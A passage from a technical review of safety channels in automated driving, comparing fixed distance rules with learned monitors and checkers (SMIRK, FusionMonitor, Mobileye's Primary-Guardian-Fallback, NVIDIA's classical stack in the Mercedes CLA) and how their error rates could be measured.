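| Direct judgement of a trajectory | The dangerous trajectory reaches the brakes and steering | The fallback replaces a working main channel | Reject any trajectory that breaks a distance limit, whatever the network's verdict |

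A fixed rule can reduce the effects of almost any false alarm, but it can compensate for a missed danger only if another component has reported the object.

### Perception that feeds a fixed rule

BMW's three sensor channels are networks of this kind. Forrai, Neelgundmath and colleagues, in *Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles*, work out the rule that such perception could feed. Their safety loop has its own sensors and a backup controller, which takes over when the car violates

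$$(x_t - x_h)^2 + (y_t - y_h)^2 \ge d_s^2$$

where $(x_h, y_h)$ is the car's position, $(x_t, y_t)$ the other vehicle's position and $d_s$ the safe distance.

A car can satisfy this condition and still be about to crash. At 50 km/h, the top speed in their urban example, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs almost 14 metres to stop. If the safe distance is 5 metres and a stationary vehicle is 15 metres ahead, the car satisfies the condition but will violate it even if it brakes immediately. Forrai and colleagues therefore call a state safe only if the backup controller, taking over at that moment, would satisfy the condition from then on. Engineers can calculate this from the car's measured response. The test vehicle's response included a 0.3-second delay, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres.

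Like the RSS formula, this calculation takes the other vehicle's position as given. If a network sometimes misplaces vehicles by up to a metre, engineers can add a metre to the safe distance, but no margin helps when the network fails to detect the vehicle. Forrai and colleagues put a two-out-of-three vote on the sensing side of the safety loop, which helps only to the extent that the three sensing systems' errors are independent.

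### Rejecting unfamiliar images

A network produces an answer for any image, including images of things that were absent from its training data. An out-of-distribution detector estimates whether an input resembles that data. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built one into SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. SMIRK works as follows:

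1. The radar reports an object, and a program calculates how soon the car would hit it. If the answer is less than four seconds, the next step begins.
2. YOLOv5s, a network with 191 layers and about 7.5 million weights, looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second network tests whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
4. Hand-written rules reject the impossible, such as a flying pedestrian.
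5. If the detection passes every test, the car brakes at full power.

The second network is an autoencoder. It compresses the patch of image into 1,024 numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Since it has practised only on the training images, it rebuilds similar images well and strange ones badly. The error is

$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ is an original pixel value, $x'_i$ the rebuilt one and $n$ the number of values. SMIRK rejects the detection if $e$ exceeds 0.004.

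A rejection prevents braking because SMIRK assists a human driver. Borg and colleagues reasoned that the driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed, whereas nobody can counteract sudden full braking for a traffic cone. This reasoning fails in a driverless car, where an alarm from the same detector should probably make the car slow down instead.

#### What the detector gained and lost

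Borg and colleagues generated all their images in the simulator, using eight human figures and five geometric shapes. The training data contained three of the people and a cylinder. The final test used people and shapes that the networks had never seen: a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid. A separate engineering team ran this test. For the 158,066 images within 80 metres, the results were:

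| | False detections | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s alone | 330 | 210 |
| YOLOv5s with the autoencoder | 23 | 2,972 |

Without the autoencoder, SMIRK exceeded its limit of one false detection per 1,000 images. With the autoencoder, it easily met the limit and rejected every cube and pyramid. But the autoencoder also removed nine correct pedestrian detections for every false detection it removed. Even that ratio understates the loss, because about half of the original false detections were children whom YOLOv5s had found but outlined inaccurately.

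The construction worker accounted for 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses. The autoencoder probably rejected this figure because of the work clothes, since the training data contained no construction workers. A detector of unfamiliar inputs cannot distinguish an unfamiliar pedestrian from an unfamiliar object. SMIRK also never reverses a rejection, so one wrongly rejected frame prevents braking for that person for the rest of the encounter.

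Within 50 metres, the share of missed pedestrians rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still below the permitted 7%. The share of five-frame sequences with at least two misses, which is covered by a separate requirement, rose from 0.13% to 2.3%. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass against a limit of 3%, but the written requirement is that 99% of sequences be free of repeated misses, which SMIRK did not achieve.

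SMIRK's developers also tried feeding whole images to the autoencoder. It then detected nightfall and heavy fog, but the background obscured the difference between a person and a cone. An autoencoder may therefore be more useful for detecting that the car has left its operational design domain than for checking individual objects. SMIRK's autoencoder could not reliably distinguish people from cylinders at distances under 10 metres, so the developers switched it off at that range.

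#### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Borg and colleagues built SMIRK's safety case using AMLAS, a method for machine learning from the University of York. AMLAS requires 34 documents and data sets, which link the hazards to requirements for the network, those requirements to the data, and the data to test results. The evidence included formal inspections by engineers from the partner organisations and 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK braked in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the brakes had almost no time to act. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 encounters with geometric shapes.

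This is a useful answer to the claim that nobody can write a traceable safety argument for a neural network. But the argument covers only a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. A requirement that allows the network to miss 7% of nearby pedestrians in single frames is also far looser than BMW's budget of one missed vehicle in two million encounters, even allowing for the many frames a car has to detect someone.

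### Unfamiliar inputs and bad plans

An out-of-distribution detector is a good safety monitor only if the main channel tends to fail on unfamiliar inputs. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) tested this using recorded drives and two frozen networks: LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images, and VAD, an end-to-end network that plans a trajectory. It scored each monitor by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

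Unfamiliarity was a moderate warning sign for LaneSegNet, with scores from 0.64 to 0.73. It was nearly useless for VAD, with scores of 0.50 or 0.53 depending on which part of the network was examined, because VAD made many of its bad plans in scenes that registered as familiar.

Monitors trained on examples of failure did much better. Advani and colleagues gave one monitor VAD's internal planning signals. They gave another only the car's motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the planned trajectory, all of which a separate computer could easily obtain.

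| What counts as a failure | Share of scenes | Monitor with internal signals | Monitor without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan is over 2 m from the human driver's path on average, or adds a collision | 31.4% | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Plan touches the road boundary where the human's did not | 15.3% | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Plan passes within 1 m of a vehicle or pedestrian | 12.8% | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Adding the main network's internal signals to the second monitor brought no measurable improvement. This helps safety engineers, because a monitor that doesn't need those signals is easier to keep separate from the main network.

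The high scores in the first row are less impressive than they look. Judging from the published failure rates, if the system had rejected the riskiest fifth of the plans, it would have caught only about 57% of the failures and wrongly rejected roughly 3% of the good plans. But most of these failures are probably harmless. At three seconds, 79% of the plans were more than a metre ahead of or behind the human driver, and only 31.5% were more than a metre to the side, so many differed mainly in speed.

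The near approaches to other road users in the last row matter far more for safety, and both monitors were worst at predicting them. The second monitor received no information about other road users, so it must have relied on indirect signs such as speed.

A monitor can also achieve a high pooled score through a simple shortcut. For errors in the planned direction of travel, a monitor that used only the driving command scored 0.80, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. On sharply curved paths alone, every monitor performed close to chance, so a safety channel built on the pooled score would mostly detect turns.

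### Predicting a collision

Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) make the closest comparison between learned monitors and fixed rules in *EvoEye*. They ran Baidu's Apollo in a simulator with its full perception system, so that Apollo made its own perception errors. One set of drives involved vehicles cutting in on a motorway, and the other a junction without traffic lights. The monitors had to recognise the frames in which a collision was less than three seconds away.

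Cheng and colleagues' learned monitor, FusionMonitor, uses the last ten frames of data from Apollo: the detected objects, their predicted paths, the planned trajectory and the control commands. It combines these into one risk score in about 6 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The researchers compared it with two fixed rules, RSS and time-to-collision (the distance to another vehicle divided by the closing speed), and with SelfOracle, which, like SMIRK's autoencoder, detects camera images that a network rebuilds badly.

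They set each monitor's threshold for a target rate of false alarms on safe frames. The table gives the share of dangerous frames that each one then recognised:

| Monitor | Motorway, 5% false alarms | Junction, 5% false alarms | Motorway, 1% false alarms | Junction, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision | 23% | 22% | 0% | 2% |
| RSS | 32% | 27% | 11% | 10% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 53% | 8% | 24% |
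| FusionMonitor | 47% | 76% | 18% | 54% |

FusionMonitor did best in every column. It could learn, for example, which combinations of traffic and planned trajectory tend to end with Apollo crashing, while the fixed rules use only positions and speeds. SelfOracle's respectable results show that unfamiliarity is sometimes informative, perhaps because the view just before a simulated crash looks unlike normal driving.

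None of these monitors is accurate enough to trigger the brakes by itself. At ten frames a second, a false alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm every ten seconds on average. With the looser threshold, about four out of five FusionMonitor alarms on the motorway were false.

A fixed rule that requires several alarms in a row can help, but it detects fewer collisions. With the looser threshold, FusionMonitor gave at least one warning before 81% of the motorway collisions, but ten consecutive warnings before only 35%. For SelfOracle, the share fell from 97% to 12%. At the junction, FusionMonitor still gave ten consecutive warnings before 72% of collisions, whereas neither fixed rule did so before more than about 1%.

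The comparison is somewhat unfair to RSS. RSS is meant to make the car brake early enough to avoid a collision, while this test measures how well a monitor predicts crashes when nothing acts on its warnings. RSS also used Apollo's own detections, so it could not react to a vehicle that Apollo had missed. FusionMonitor has the same weakness because it gets its traffic data from the system it is supposed to check.

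Cheng and colleagues also retrain the monitor on its mistakes. A search program looks for simulated drives in which the monitor misses a collision or raises a false alarm, and adds them to the training data. On dangerous drives that the monitor had previously missed, this method scored up to 9.7 percentage points better than the best alternative way of choosing drives, on a measure that combines missed hazards and false alarms. The retraining happens in simulation, so a manufacturer could still install the result as a frozen network, but each retrained version would need a new safety assessment.

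### Judging a proposed trajectory

A trajectory judge has more direct control than a risk monitor because its output determines which plan the car follows. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) propose Daruma, a design in which several complete driving channels evaluate each other. Like the Safety Shell, it tests every trajectory against every world model, so three channels give nine risk estimates. Another component combines these estimates with fault reports into a safety score for each channel, and the arbiter selects a channel with a good score.

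Fu and colleagues warn against simply following the majority of channels. In their example, two channels plan to drive straight and only the third plans to stop for a child crossing the road. They list three other ways to compare the channels: overlaying the planned paths and objects geometrically, calculating the collision risk as the Safety Shell does, or training a neural network on the channels' outputs. An engineer can trace a mistake in the geometric overlay. A network might weigh the disagreements better, but if it scored the wrong channel highly, the arbiter would give control to the worse channel. Designers can limit this risk by using the overlay to exclude any trajectory that runs into an object reported by any channel, and using the network only to choose among the rest.

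Their experiment tested the idea behind Daruma, not Daruma itself. Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot processed the same simulated drives through a junction while a script controlled the car. The researchers found 42 errors, including 23 missed objects and 4 false detections. Apollo missed 2 objects, Autoware.Auto 4 and openpilot 17. In one drive, Apollo detected a cyclist only after the cyclist had crossed the car's path, while the less capable Autoware.Auto had tracked the cyclist from the edge of the junction. The channels erred at different moments, but they had different sensors and two were designed for other places (car parks and motorways), so a designer cannot tell from the experiment how often a judge would pick the right channel.

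*AutoAgent0* (2026) uses a vision-language model, a large network trained on both images and text, as the judge. The paper compares this model in two simulated encounters with RSS, a monitor of the planner's uncertainty, and model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best manoeuvre within set limits. When a pedestrian stood in the lane, every method except the uncertainty monitor prevented a collision. When animals crossed the road, only the vision-language model prevented a collision.

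RSS had detected the animals and requested braking, but the arbiter scored the main planner's trajectory higher and did not act on the request. The fault therefore lay in how little authority the arbiter gave the rule, and a rule with veto power might have prevented that collision too. Two chosen encounters also cannot show how often the learned judge would stop a car without cause.

### What a proof about a network can cover

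Formal verification tries to prove a statement about every input in a defined set, whereas testing only samples a network's behaviour. The simplified pedestrian detector described earlier allows an exact proof. It has 100,000 weights of size 0.001, so changing every brightness value by at most $\delta$ can move the score by at most $100\,\delta$. If an image scores 60, the detector will still report a pedestrian as long as each brightness value changes by less than 0.6 levels. The proof covers every image altered within that limit, but all of them are near-copies of one original that a person has already labelled.

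A stronger kind of statement is possible when the inputs are physical quantities. Suppose a small network receives the distance $d$ to an obstacle in metres and the car's speed $v$ in m/s, and requests braking when the following score is positive:

$$\text{score} = \max(0,\, 2v - d) - \max(0,\, d - v) - 5$$

An engineer wants to prove that the network always brakes for obstacles within 10 metres at speeds from 15 to 20 m/s. In that range, $2v - d$ lies between 20 and 40, and $d - v$ is always negative, so the second term is zero. The score is at least 15, so the network brakes in every case, including untested ones.

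Larger networks are harder to verify because each unit may be on or off, so in the worst case the number of combinations doubles with every unit. *Reluplex* (Katz and colleagues, 2017) proved such statements about aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Later tools can verify image networks with far more weights, but mostly for tiny changes to one image at a time. Borg and colleagues relied on testing for SMIRK's detector because they consider it substantially more mature than formal verification.

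Image networks are hard to verify formally because they are large and lack a complete specification to verify them against. Formal verification therefore suits a small risk predictor or trajectory judge that takes distances and speeds as input much better than it suits perception. Even for these small networks, the provable properties tend to be ones that an engineer could have programmed directly. If a team can prove that its network always brakes when an obstacle is inside the stopping distance, it can instead run that rule alongside the network and skip the proof.

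### What checks the checker?

Engineers who want a deterministic safety channel have the same objection to all these designs. The car has a checker because nobody can verify the main network. Nobody can fully verify a learned checker either, so by the same reasoning it needs its own checker. The chain can end only with a component that people can verify directly. If that component is good enough to supervise the learned checker, it could have supervised the main channel; otherwise, the added networks make the system larger without making it more certain.

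The extra network can still prevent crashes, although the objection is sound as a point about proof. Two imperfect channels can compensate for each other's errors if they miss different things. In one test by Hanselaar and colleagues, one channel missed a pedestrian in the lane and the other missed a vehicle beside it, yet every design with a second channel avoided a collision. A checker that uses only distances will accept every plan to drive through a red light, even if its logic is perfect, whereas a checker with a network that recognises 95% of red lights will reject most such plans. The benefit is smaller if the checker's network tends to make the same errors as the main network.

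The objection also depends on the learned checker replacing the verified rule. A designer can keep both and let either one trigger braking. The network then cannot cancel the rule's interventions, so whatever engineers have proved about the rule's ability to brake remains true without a supervisor for the network. SMIRK has the opposite arrangement, in which a network can block braking, and this led to 2,762 additional misses.

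When a neural network and another component can each trigger braking, the false alarms of both add up, and the network can brake hard on an empty motorway. A fixed limit on how hard and how often the network may brake would contain most of that danger, but some stops would be late or incomplete.

### The measurement that would decide

Whether a better-sighted checker is worth its extra false alarms is a question about rates. For any checker, the number of serious crashes per hour that remain or that it causes is roughly

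$$C = \lambda m + f h$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of plans per hour by the main channel that would lead to a serious crash, $m$ is the share of them that the checker fails to stop, $f$ is the number of false interventions per hour, and $h$ is the probability that a false intervention causes an equally serious crash.

Suppose the main channel makes such a plan once in 10,000 hours, and a fixed rule fails to stop 40% of these plans while a learned checker fails to stop 10%. The learned checker then prevents three more crashes per 100,000 hours. If, as in the earlier example, one false intervention in 1,000 causes a serious crash, 3,000 more false interventions in that time, or one every 33 hours, would cancel this advantage. With FusionMonitor's rate of false alarms, the advantage would disappear almost at once unless a further rule filtered out nearly all of them.

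None of the experiments above measured all four quantities. SMIRK's test counted errors in single images, Advani and colleagues used recorded drives, where no monitor could change the outcome, and Cheng and colleagues measured warnings but not whether they prevented crashes.

A manufacturer could obtain the missing numbers by running both checkers silently in the same fleet, with the same main channel, and recording when each would have intervened. Engineers would then reconstruct every dangerous plan in simulation, let each checker act, and see whether the car still crashed. They would have to find the dangerous plans independently of both checkers, for instance from crashes, near misses and takeovers by safety drivers. They would also have to repeat the comparison after retraining the main channel, because the new version may make mistakes that a particular checker is worse at catching.

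This takes far less driving than proving that a system meets an absolute target. At the rates assumed above, a million hours of driving would yield about 100 dangerous plans, of which the rule would stop about 60 and the network about 90, a difference much too large to be due to chance. A thousand cars driving eight hours a day would log those hours in about four months. The same records would also show how many dangerous plans the two would miss together, which could range from none, if the rule stopped all ten plans that the network missed, to ten, if it stopped none of them.

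## What production vehicles put in the safety channel

A manufacturer whose cars run two driving systems side by side could collect such records from its own customers. Mercedes-Benz already sells such a car, and Mobileye has designed a more elaborate version for unsupervised driving. Companies describe these systems mostly in slides, product pages and interviews, so some entries below rest on inference.

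| | NVIDIA DRIVE AV in the Mercedes-Benz CLA | Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback | One end-to-end network with a supervising driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| What proposes the trajectory | An end-to-end network | The Primary, a complete driving system | The network |
| What checks it | A "classical" stack, at every frame | The Guardian | The driver |
| Learned parts of the checker | Almost certainly its perception | Not stated | None |
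| What the two share | One main chip; use of sensors not stated | Cameras kept apart from radar and lidar; computers not stated | Only the road they both watch |
| What happens on disagreement | A fallback plan replaces the network's plan | The Fallback drives | The driver takes over |

### Two stacks in a Mercedes

The Mercedes CLA's driver-assistance system drives on motorways and city streets while the driver supervises. NVIDIA wrote its driving software, DRIVE AV, with help from Mercedes. Xinzhou Wu, who runs NVIDIA's automotive business, describes the design in The Verge's *Even Nvidia's head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026). The main channel is an end-to-end network that turns camera pixels into a trajectory. A second stack, which Wu calls "Big Brother", is made of separate modules. It runs in parallel and checks every trajectory the network produces.

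Wu describes the check both as the classical stack verifying that the network's trajectory is safe and as software comparing the two stacks' trajectories. These checks can give different results. If a van blocks the lane, the network may plan to pass it while the classical stack plans to wait, and both plans may be safe. A collision check would then accept the network's plan, but a check for agreement would reject it because the plans differ. Wu doesn't say which criterion applies or how often the classical stack rejects the network's trajectory.

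A diagram from NVIDIA (2025) shows two possible outputs, a "Validated E2E [end-to-end] Plan" or a "Fallback Plan". NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the arbiter that chooses between them a "policy and safety evaluator". According to TechInformed (2026), Huang said it returns to the simpler stack when the system is "not very confident".

Confidence alone would be a poor trigger, because the end-to-end planner that Advani and colleagues tested made many of its bad plans in scenes that registered as familiar. The evaluator therefore also needs the classical stack's view of the road. Huang's description may not fit the car on sale either. He was describing Alpamayo, NVIDIA's family of models that reason about a scene step by step, and Wu expects the language-based reasoning model to arrive with the next generation of vehicles because the current car's computer is too limited.

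Wu also says that a stack with many modules usually takes several hundred milliseconds to turn sensor data into a trajectory, whereas NVIDIA keeps the end-to-end network within 100. At 50 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds and 4.2 metres in 300. If the CLA's classical stack is as slow as Wu's general figure, it checks each new trajectory against an older picture of the road. When a child runs into the road, the network could already be steering around the child before the classical stack has detected anyone. Depending on its criterion, the checker might then reject the swerve as unnecessary.

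Quartz, whose reporter rode through San Francisco in a CLA, describes another safeguard. For every input, the system runs ten quick simulations of what might happen next and commits to a move when eight agree. This could filter out an erratic plan. But if all ten simulations start from the same list of objects, and that list lacks a pedestrian, they will agree on the wrong move.

### What "classical" means

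NVIDIA describes DRIVE AV on its product page as a combination of "classical perception" and end-to-end models. In a blog post on its Halos safety software, NVIDIA says the guardrails consist of "deterministic, rule-based functions" and lists "world model perception" among them. A reader could easily conclude that the CLA's safety channel contains no neural networks.

That is very unlikely. According to NVIDIA's safety report, the perception module in its driving software combines deep learning with traditional signal processing, and more than 20 neural networks run at the same time. The report characterises even the older, modular generation of driving software by its use of several perception networks. It does not explicitly link this module to the CLA's safety stack. But in S&P Global Mobility's *Q&A with NVIDIA*, Ali Kani, a vice president in NVIDIA's automotive business, said that a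 car's world model typically comes from "BEV transformers" and that NVIDIA has this capability. These are neural networks that turn sensor data into a bird's-eye view of the road.

The sensors support the same conclusion. Quartz lists ten cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors but no lidar, which rules out the geometric lidar checkers described earlier. A stack that plans its own route through a city from these sensors has to find lanes, traffic lights and pedestrians largely in camera images, a task that hand-written programs do badly.

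"Classical" therefore most likely describes a modular stack in which learned perception feeds hand-written rules. BMW's Level 3 system has the same arrangement, but BMW's engineers say openly that the tracking channels in their worked example are neural networks.

Wu argues for the classical stack on the grounds that engineers can verify each of its components with the established standard, ISO 26262. This is credible for the planning rules and distance checks. But a perception network, in either stack, has no specification to verify it against, and engineers can't interpret its weights. Huang's argument has the same limit. In *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan* (Hawkins, 2026), Huang says the classical stack is so important because, with Alpamayo, "we don't know what it can't do". Nobody knows everything that a perception network can't do either, although its errors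 are easier to find because engineers can compare its list of objects with the scene.

The second stack can still prevent many crashes. A modular perception system and an end-to-end planner learn different tasks, so the planner may swerve towards a cyclist whom the perception system has tracked correctly. It is unclear how often both overlook the same object. Kani claims redundancy in sensing, planning and execution in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, but does not explain whether the stacks use different sensors. If both depend on the same cameras, glare or dirt can blind both at once.

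### What a supervised car can show

Mercedes's chief executive, Ola Källenius, called the system "a very sophisticated level two system", according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). Kani said during the ride with Quartz that a Level 2 car is telling its driver "you cannot trust me".

The classical stack in the CLA's safety channel can be useful without ever having to find a place to stop, because the driver takes over after a failure. The driver is also the backup for hardware failures, since the car has a single Orin chip and its failure can disable both stacks.

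NVIDIA plans different hardware for Level 4. Wu describes a set of 14 cameras, seven radars and three lidars, and Quartz reports that two of NVIDIA's newer Thor computers will process the data. Wu says such a car must be able to reach a safe place and pull over after any single failure. NVIDIA already describes the new Mercedes S-Class, which also pairs an end-to-end network with a classical stack, as having an "L4-ready architecture". The software structure may carry over, but results from the CLA's perception do not automatically transfer to a car with different sensors and larger networks.

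An automated vehicle also requires far more evidence than a supervised system. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, gives illustrative targets for both. One target for a supervised system that drives in cities is at most one junction conflict per 20,000 hours of a kind that people could not generally control. For an automated vehicle, the paper cites at most one fatality per 10 million to 100 million hours. At the 5% risk used earlier, demonstrating either target takes about three times as many hours without such an event.

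A thousand cars driving eight hours a day would log the 60,000 hours needed for the first target in about a week, but they would need ten to a hundred years for the fatality target. Topan and colleagues therefore rely heavily on simulation, which developers must also prove is realistic.

A safety channel may brake unnecessarily only very rarely. Another of their example targets allows an emergency braking system one false activation at high speed in 10,000 hours, or one in 360 million frames at ten frames a second. Even at its stricter setting, the learned monitor FusionMonitor gave a false alarm about every ten seconds.

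Supervised driving can still produce useful data on the checker. The most informative cases would be those where the driver braked but neither stack had flagged a problem, because both stacks may have made the same error. A supervised car can collect these cases without anyone getting hurt. A low number of crashes would be much weaker evidence, because an attentive driver prevents crashes that the two stacks would not have prevented.

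### Mobileye's answer to three different plans

Mobileye's approach starts from majority voting. When a car follows another vehicle, its camera, radar and lidar systems each decide whether to brake hard. With only two options, at least two of the three systems always agree. But many decisions have more than two options, and then there may be no majority, as when one system chooses to steer left, another right and the third straight on. Averaging the choices would not help, because the average of a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to the right of it can run straight into the obstacle.

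Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, presented a way around this in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* in 2024. In their design, a system called the Primary produces an answer, such as the position of the lane, and a second system, the Guardian, only checks whether that answer is valid. If it is, the car follows the Primary. If not, the car follows a third system, the Fallback. Mobileye applies the same rule to whole trajectories, where the Primary and the Fallback are each a complete self-driving system.

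The design turns a question with countless answers into one with two, so the logic of the majority works again. Suppose each system errs with a probability of $\epsilon$ and the errors are independent. The car then follows a wrong answer in three cases:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it, with probability $\epsilon^2$.
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects it, and the Fallback is wrong too, with probability $\epsilon^2(1-\epsilon)$.
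- The Primary is right, the Guardian rejects it anyway, and the Fallback is wrong, again with probability $\epsilon^2(1-\epsilon)$.

The total is

$$P = 3\epsilon^2 - 2\epsilon^3$$

which is exactly the error probability of a two-out-of-three vote. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz state the result as an error of order $\epsilon^2$. If each system fails in one hour out of 1,000, the combination fails in about one out of 333,000.

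A wrong rejection does much less harm in this design than in the architectures that stop the car, because a complete driving system takes over and the journey continues. However, the manufacturer has to build that second system, and, as in AD-EYE, nothing checks the Fallback once it is driving. Switching can also create a danger that neither plan contains. If the Primary has begun to pass an obstacle on the left and the Fallback plans to pass on the right, a switch halfway through could send the car towards the obstacle. The formula leaves out this danger because it treats every decision as separate.

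Its greatest weakness is that it assumes the Primary and the Guardian fail independently. If a tenth of the Primary's errors have a cause that also makes the Guardian fail, both fail together in about one hour out of 10,000. The combination is then only about ten times more reliable than a single system, instead of 333 times.

The likelihood of such shared errors depends partly on how the Guardian works, which Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz do not specify. It could be a network, a set of rules or a mixture of the two. Judging where the lane is requires some perception, and Mobileye's perception relies on transformers. The company also uses the formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but these depend on perception too.

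### Cameras on one side, radar and lidar on the other

Mobileye tries to achieve independence by separating the sensors. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) criticises the common practice of merging all sensor data into a single world model. An error in merging the data then affects the car's only view of the road. Mobileye instead built one driving system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and lidar. Each has its own world model and can drive the car alone, and the company tested them in separate fleets. In the combined car, the camera system is primary and the other is the backup. Mobileye also adapted the camera system for SuperVision, a driver-assistance product.

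In the 2024 slides, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz add a mathematical argument against merging everything in one network. In their artificial example, the right answer is either +1 or −1. The radar and lidar signals each give it directly, with a small error rate $\epsilon$. The camera signal is equally accurate, but it gives the answer only as the product of three numbers, each of which looks random by itself.

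A network trained on camera, radar and lidar together quickly learns to copy the radar or the lidar, which makes it right in all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. It can't improve further using only those two signals, because it can't tell which is right when they disagree. Only the rare remaining errors push it to learn the camera's harder pattern, so learning that pattern takes about $1/\epsilon$ times as long as it would from the camera alone, or 1,000 times as long with one error in 1,000. Three separately trained systems with a majority vote avoid this problem and reach an error of order $\epsilon^2$.

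The example is deliberately simple, and developers of a combined network could train its camera part separately first. But it shows a real risk for safety channels, which is that the network in a car with three kinds of sensor can learn to depend on only one or two.

Mobileye expects separate systems to reduce testing from millions of hours to tens of thousands. This works only if the two systems fail independently. Test data alone can hardly prove that, so Mobileye also needs physical reasons to expect different errors. Darkness, for example, impairs cameras but not radar. However, both of Mobileye's systems use the same formulas for safe distances, so both may accept a gap that is too short if another car brakes harder than the formulas assume.

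The two sensor groups also do not correspond directly to the three roles. In a braking example, Mobileye uses the camera as the Primary, the radar as the Guardian and the lidar as the Fallback. If radar and lidar still share one world model, as in the 2020 design, a single error in that model could make the Guardian reject a good plan and the Fallback follow a bad one.

### What the certificates cover

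Mobileye (2026) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had certified its "AV safety approach" for Level 4. TÜV SÜD's auditors spent a year reviewing Mobileye's safety management system, meaning its processes, its policies and the way it assigns responsibility for safety in development, testing and operation. In March 2026 they recommended a report confirming that the system meets Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, the European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles.

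This evidence about the organisation is relevant because a company with sound processes is more likely to notice if its Guardian and Primary share a weakness. But Mobileye's announcement describes no vehicle test, no review of the Guardian's design and no measured error rate, so it doesn't help decide whether a learned checker is safe enough.

NVIDIA has a comparable assessment for its planned Level 4 system. Topan and colleagues report that TÜV Rheinland assessed the safety management planning and testing strategy. NVIDIA's hardware and operating system have stricter certificates. TÜV SÜD certified the operating system, DriveOS 6.0, to ASIL D. This certificate supports the claim that a fault in one program will not disturb another, and it gives a network a dependable platform to run on. It does not cover the weights that determine whether the network detects a pedestrian.

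The same distinction applies to the tens of thousands of monitors that Kani mentioned to S&P Global Mobility. Kani compared them to the codes that detect corrupted computer memory. Like watchdogs, such monitors can miss a network's failure to detect a pedestrian.

### Single networks and hybrids

Tesla relies exclusively on end-to-end neural networks, according to Hawkins. Quartz reports that Tesla still described the system as supervised, which makes the driver the safety channel. A human driver is in some ways an excellent checker, with separate senses and a broad understanding of traffic, but may react too late if inattentive. If Tesla removed the driver and added no other check, a wrong trajectory would reach the brakes and steering unchecked.

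The British company Wayve also aims for a single network. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, its chief executive, Alex Kendall, gives a commercial reason. Wayve can spread the cost over "one large intelligence" and adapt it to each customer's vehicle instead of building a network for every application. Each car could still have a separate checker, so Kendall's remark does not show that Wayve's vehicles would drive without one. Kani names Wayve among the companies writing software for NVIDIA's Level 4 hardware, where another supplier's guardrails could run alongside Wayve's software.

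Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz argue that a network trained to imitate people learns common behaviour, even when that behaviour is wrong. Most drivers slow down at a stop sign without stopping completely, so the network learns to do the same. A checker trained on the same drives would probably accept this, whereas a fixed rule would reject it, provided that some component had recognised the sign. Mobileye does generate driving commands directly from camera images, but only in an additional component that it expects to be less reliable.

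Waymo's driverless robotaxis combine learned and hand-written components. Hawkins calls the system a hybrid and notes that several operators pair end-to-end networks with explicit safety rules. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, who compete with Waymo, classify it as a compound system centred on lidar. Neither label shows which parts are learned and which are hand-written. A hybrid could use hand-written rules to reject a learned trajectory, or learned risk scores to choose among hand-written ones, and these designs fail differently. The distinction matters most for Waymo because no driver in the car can correct a wrong decision.

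### Whole-vehicle results

The CLA achieved the best overall score among the 49 models that Euro NCAP, Europe's independent crash-test programme, examined in 2025. Kani presents this as support for NVIDIA's approach. Part of the score reflects how well the car's body protects people in a crash. Other parts cover automatic emergency braking and lane keeping. NVIDIA counts its emergency braking among the Halos guardrails, so the tests exercise some of the safety channel, but only in set scenarios. They don't test whether the classical stack would reject a dangerous plan from the end-to-end network.

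Crash rates from the road have a similar limit, because they reflect the main channel and the safety channel together. Suppose one car's main channel makes a plan that would cause a serious crash once in a million hours, and its checker catches none of these plans. Another car's main channel makes such a plan once in 10,000 hours, but its checker stops 99% of them. Leaving aside crashes caused by false alarms, both cars have one serious crash per million hours, so nobody could tell from the crash statistics that the second car has a far better safety channel.

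The difference would appear if retraining made both cars' main channels ten times worse in some rare situation, because the second car's checker would still have a good chance of catching the new errors. Hawkins puts Waymo's total at nearly 200 million miles without a driver and Tesla's at more than 8.5 billion with one. Only Waymo's miles are direct evidence of how a complete system performs without supervision, but neither total shows how much of a fleet's safety is due to its safety channel.

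## What the standards for AI components allow

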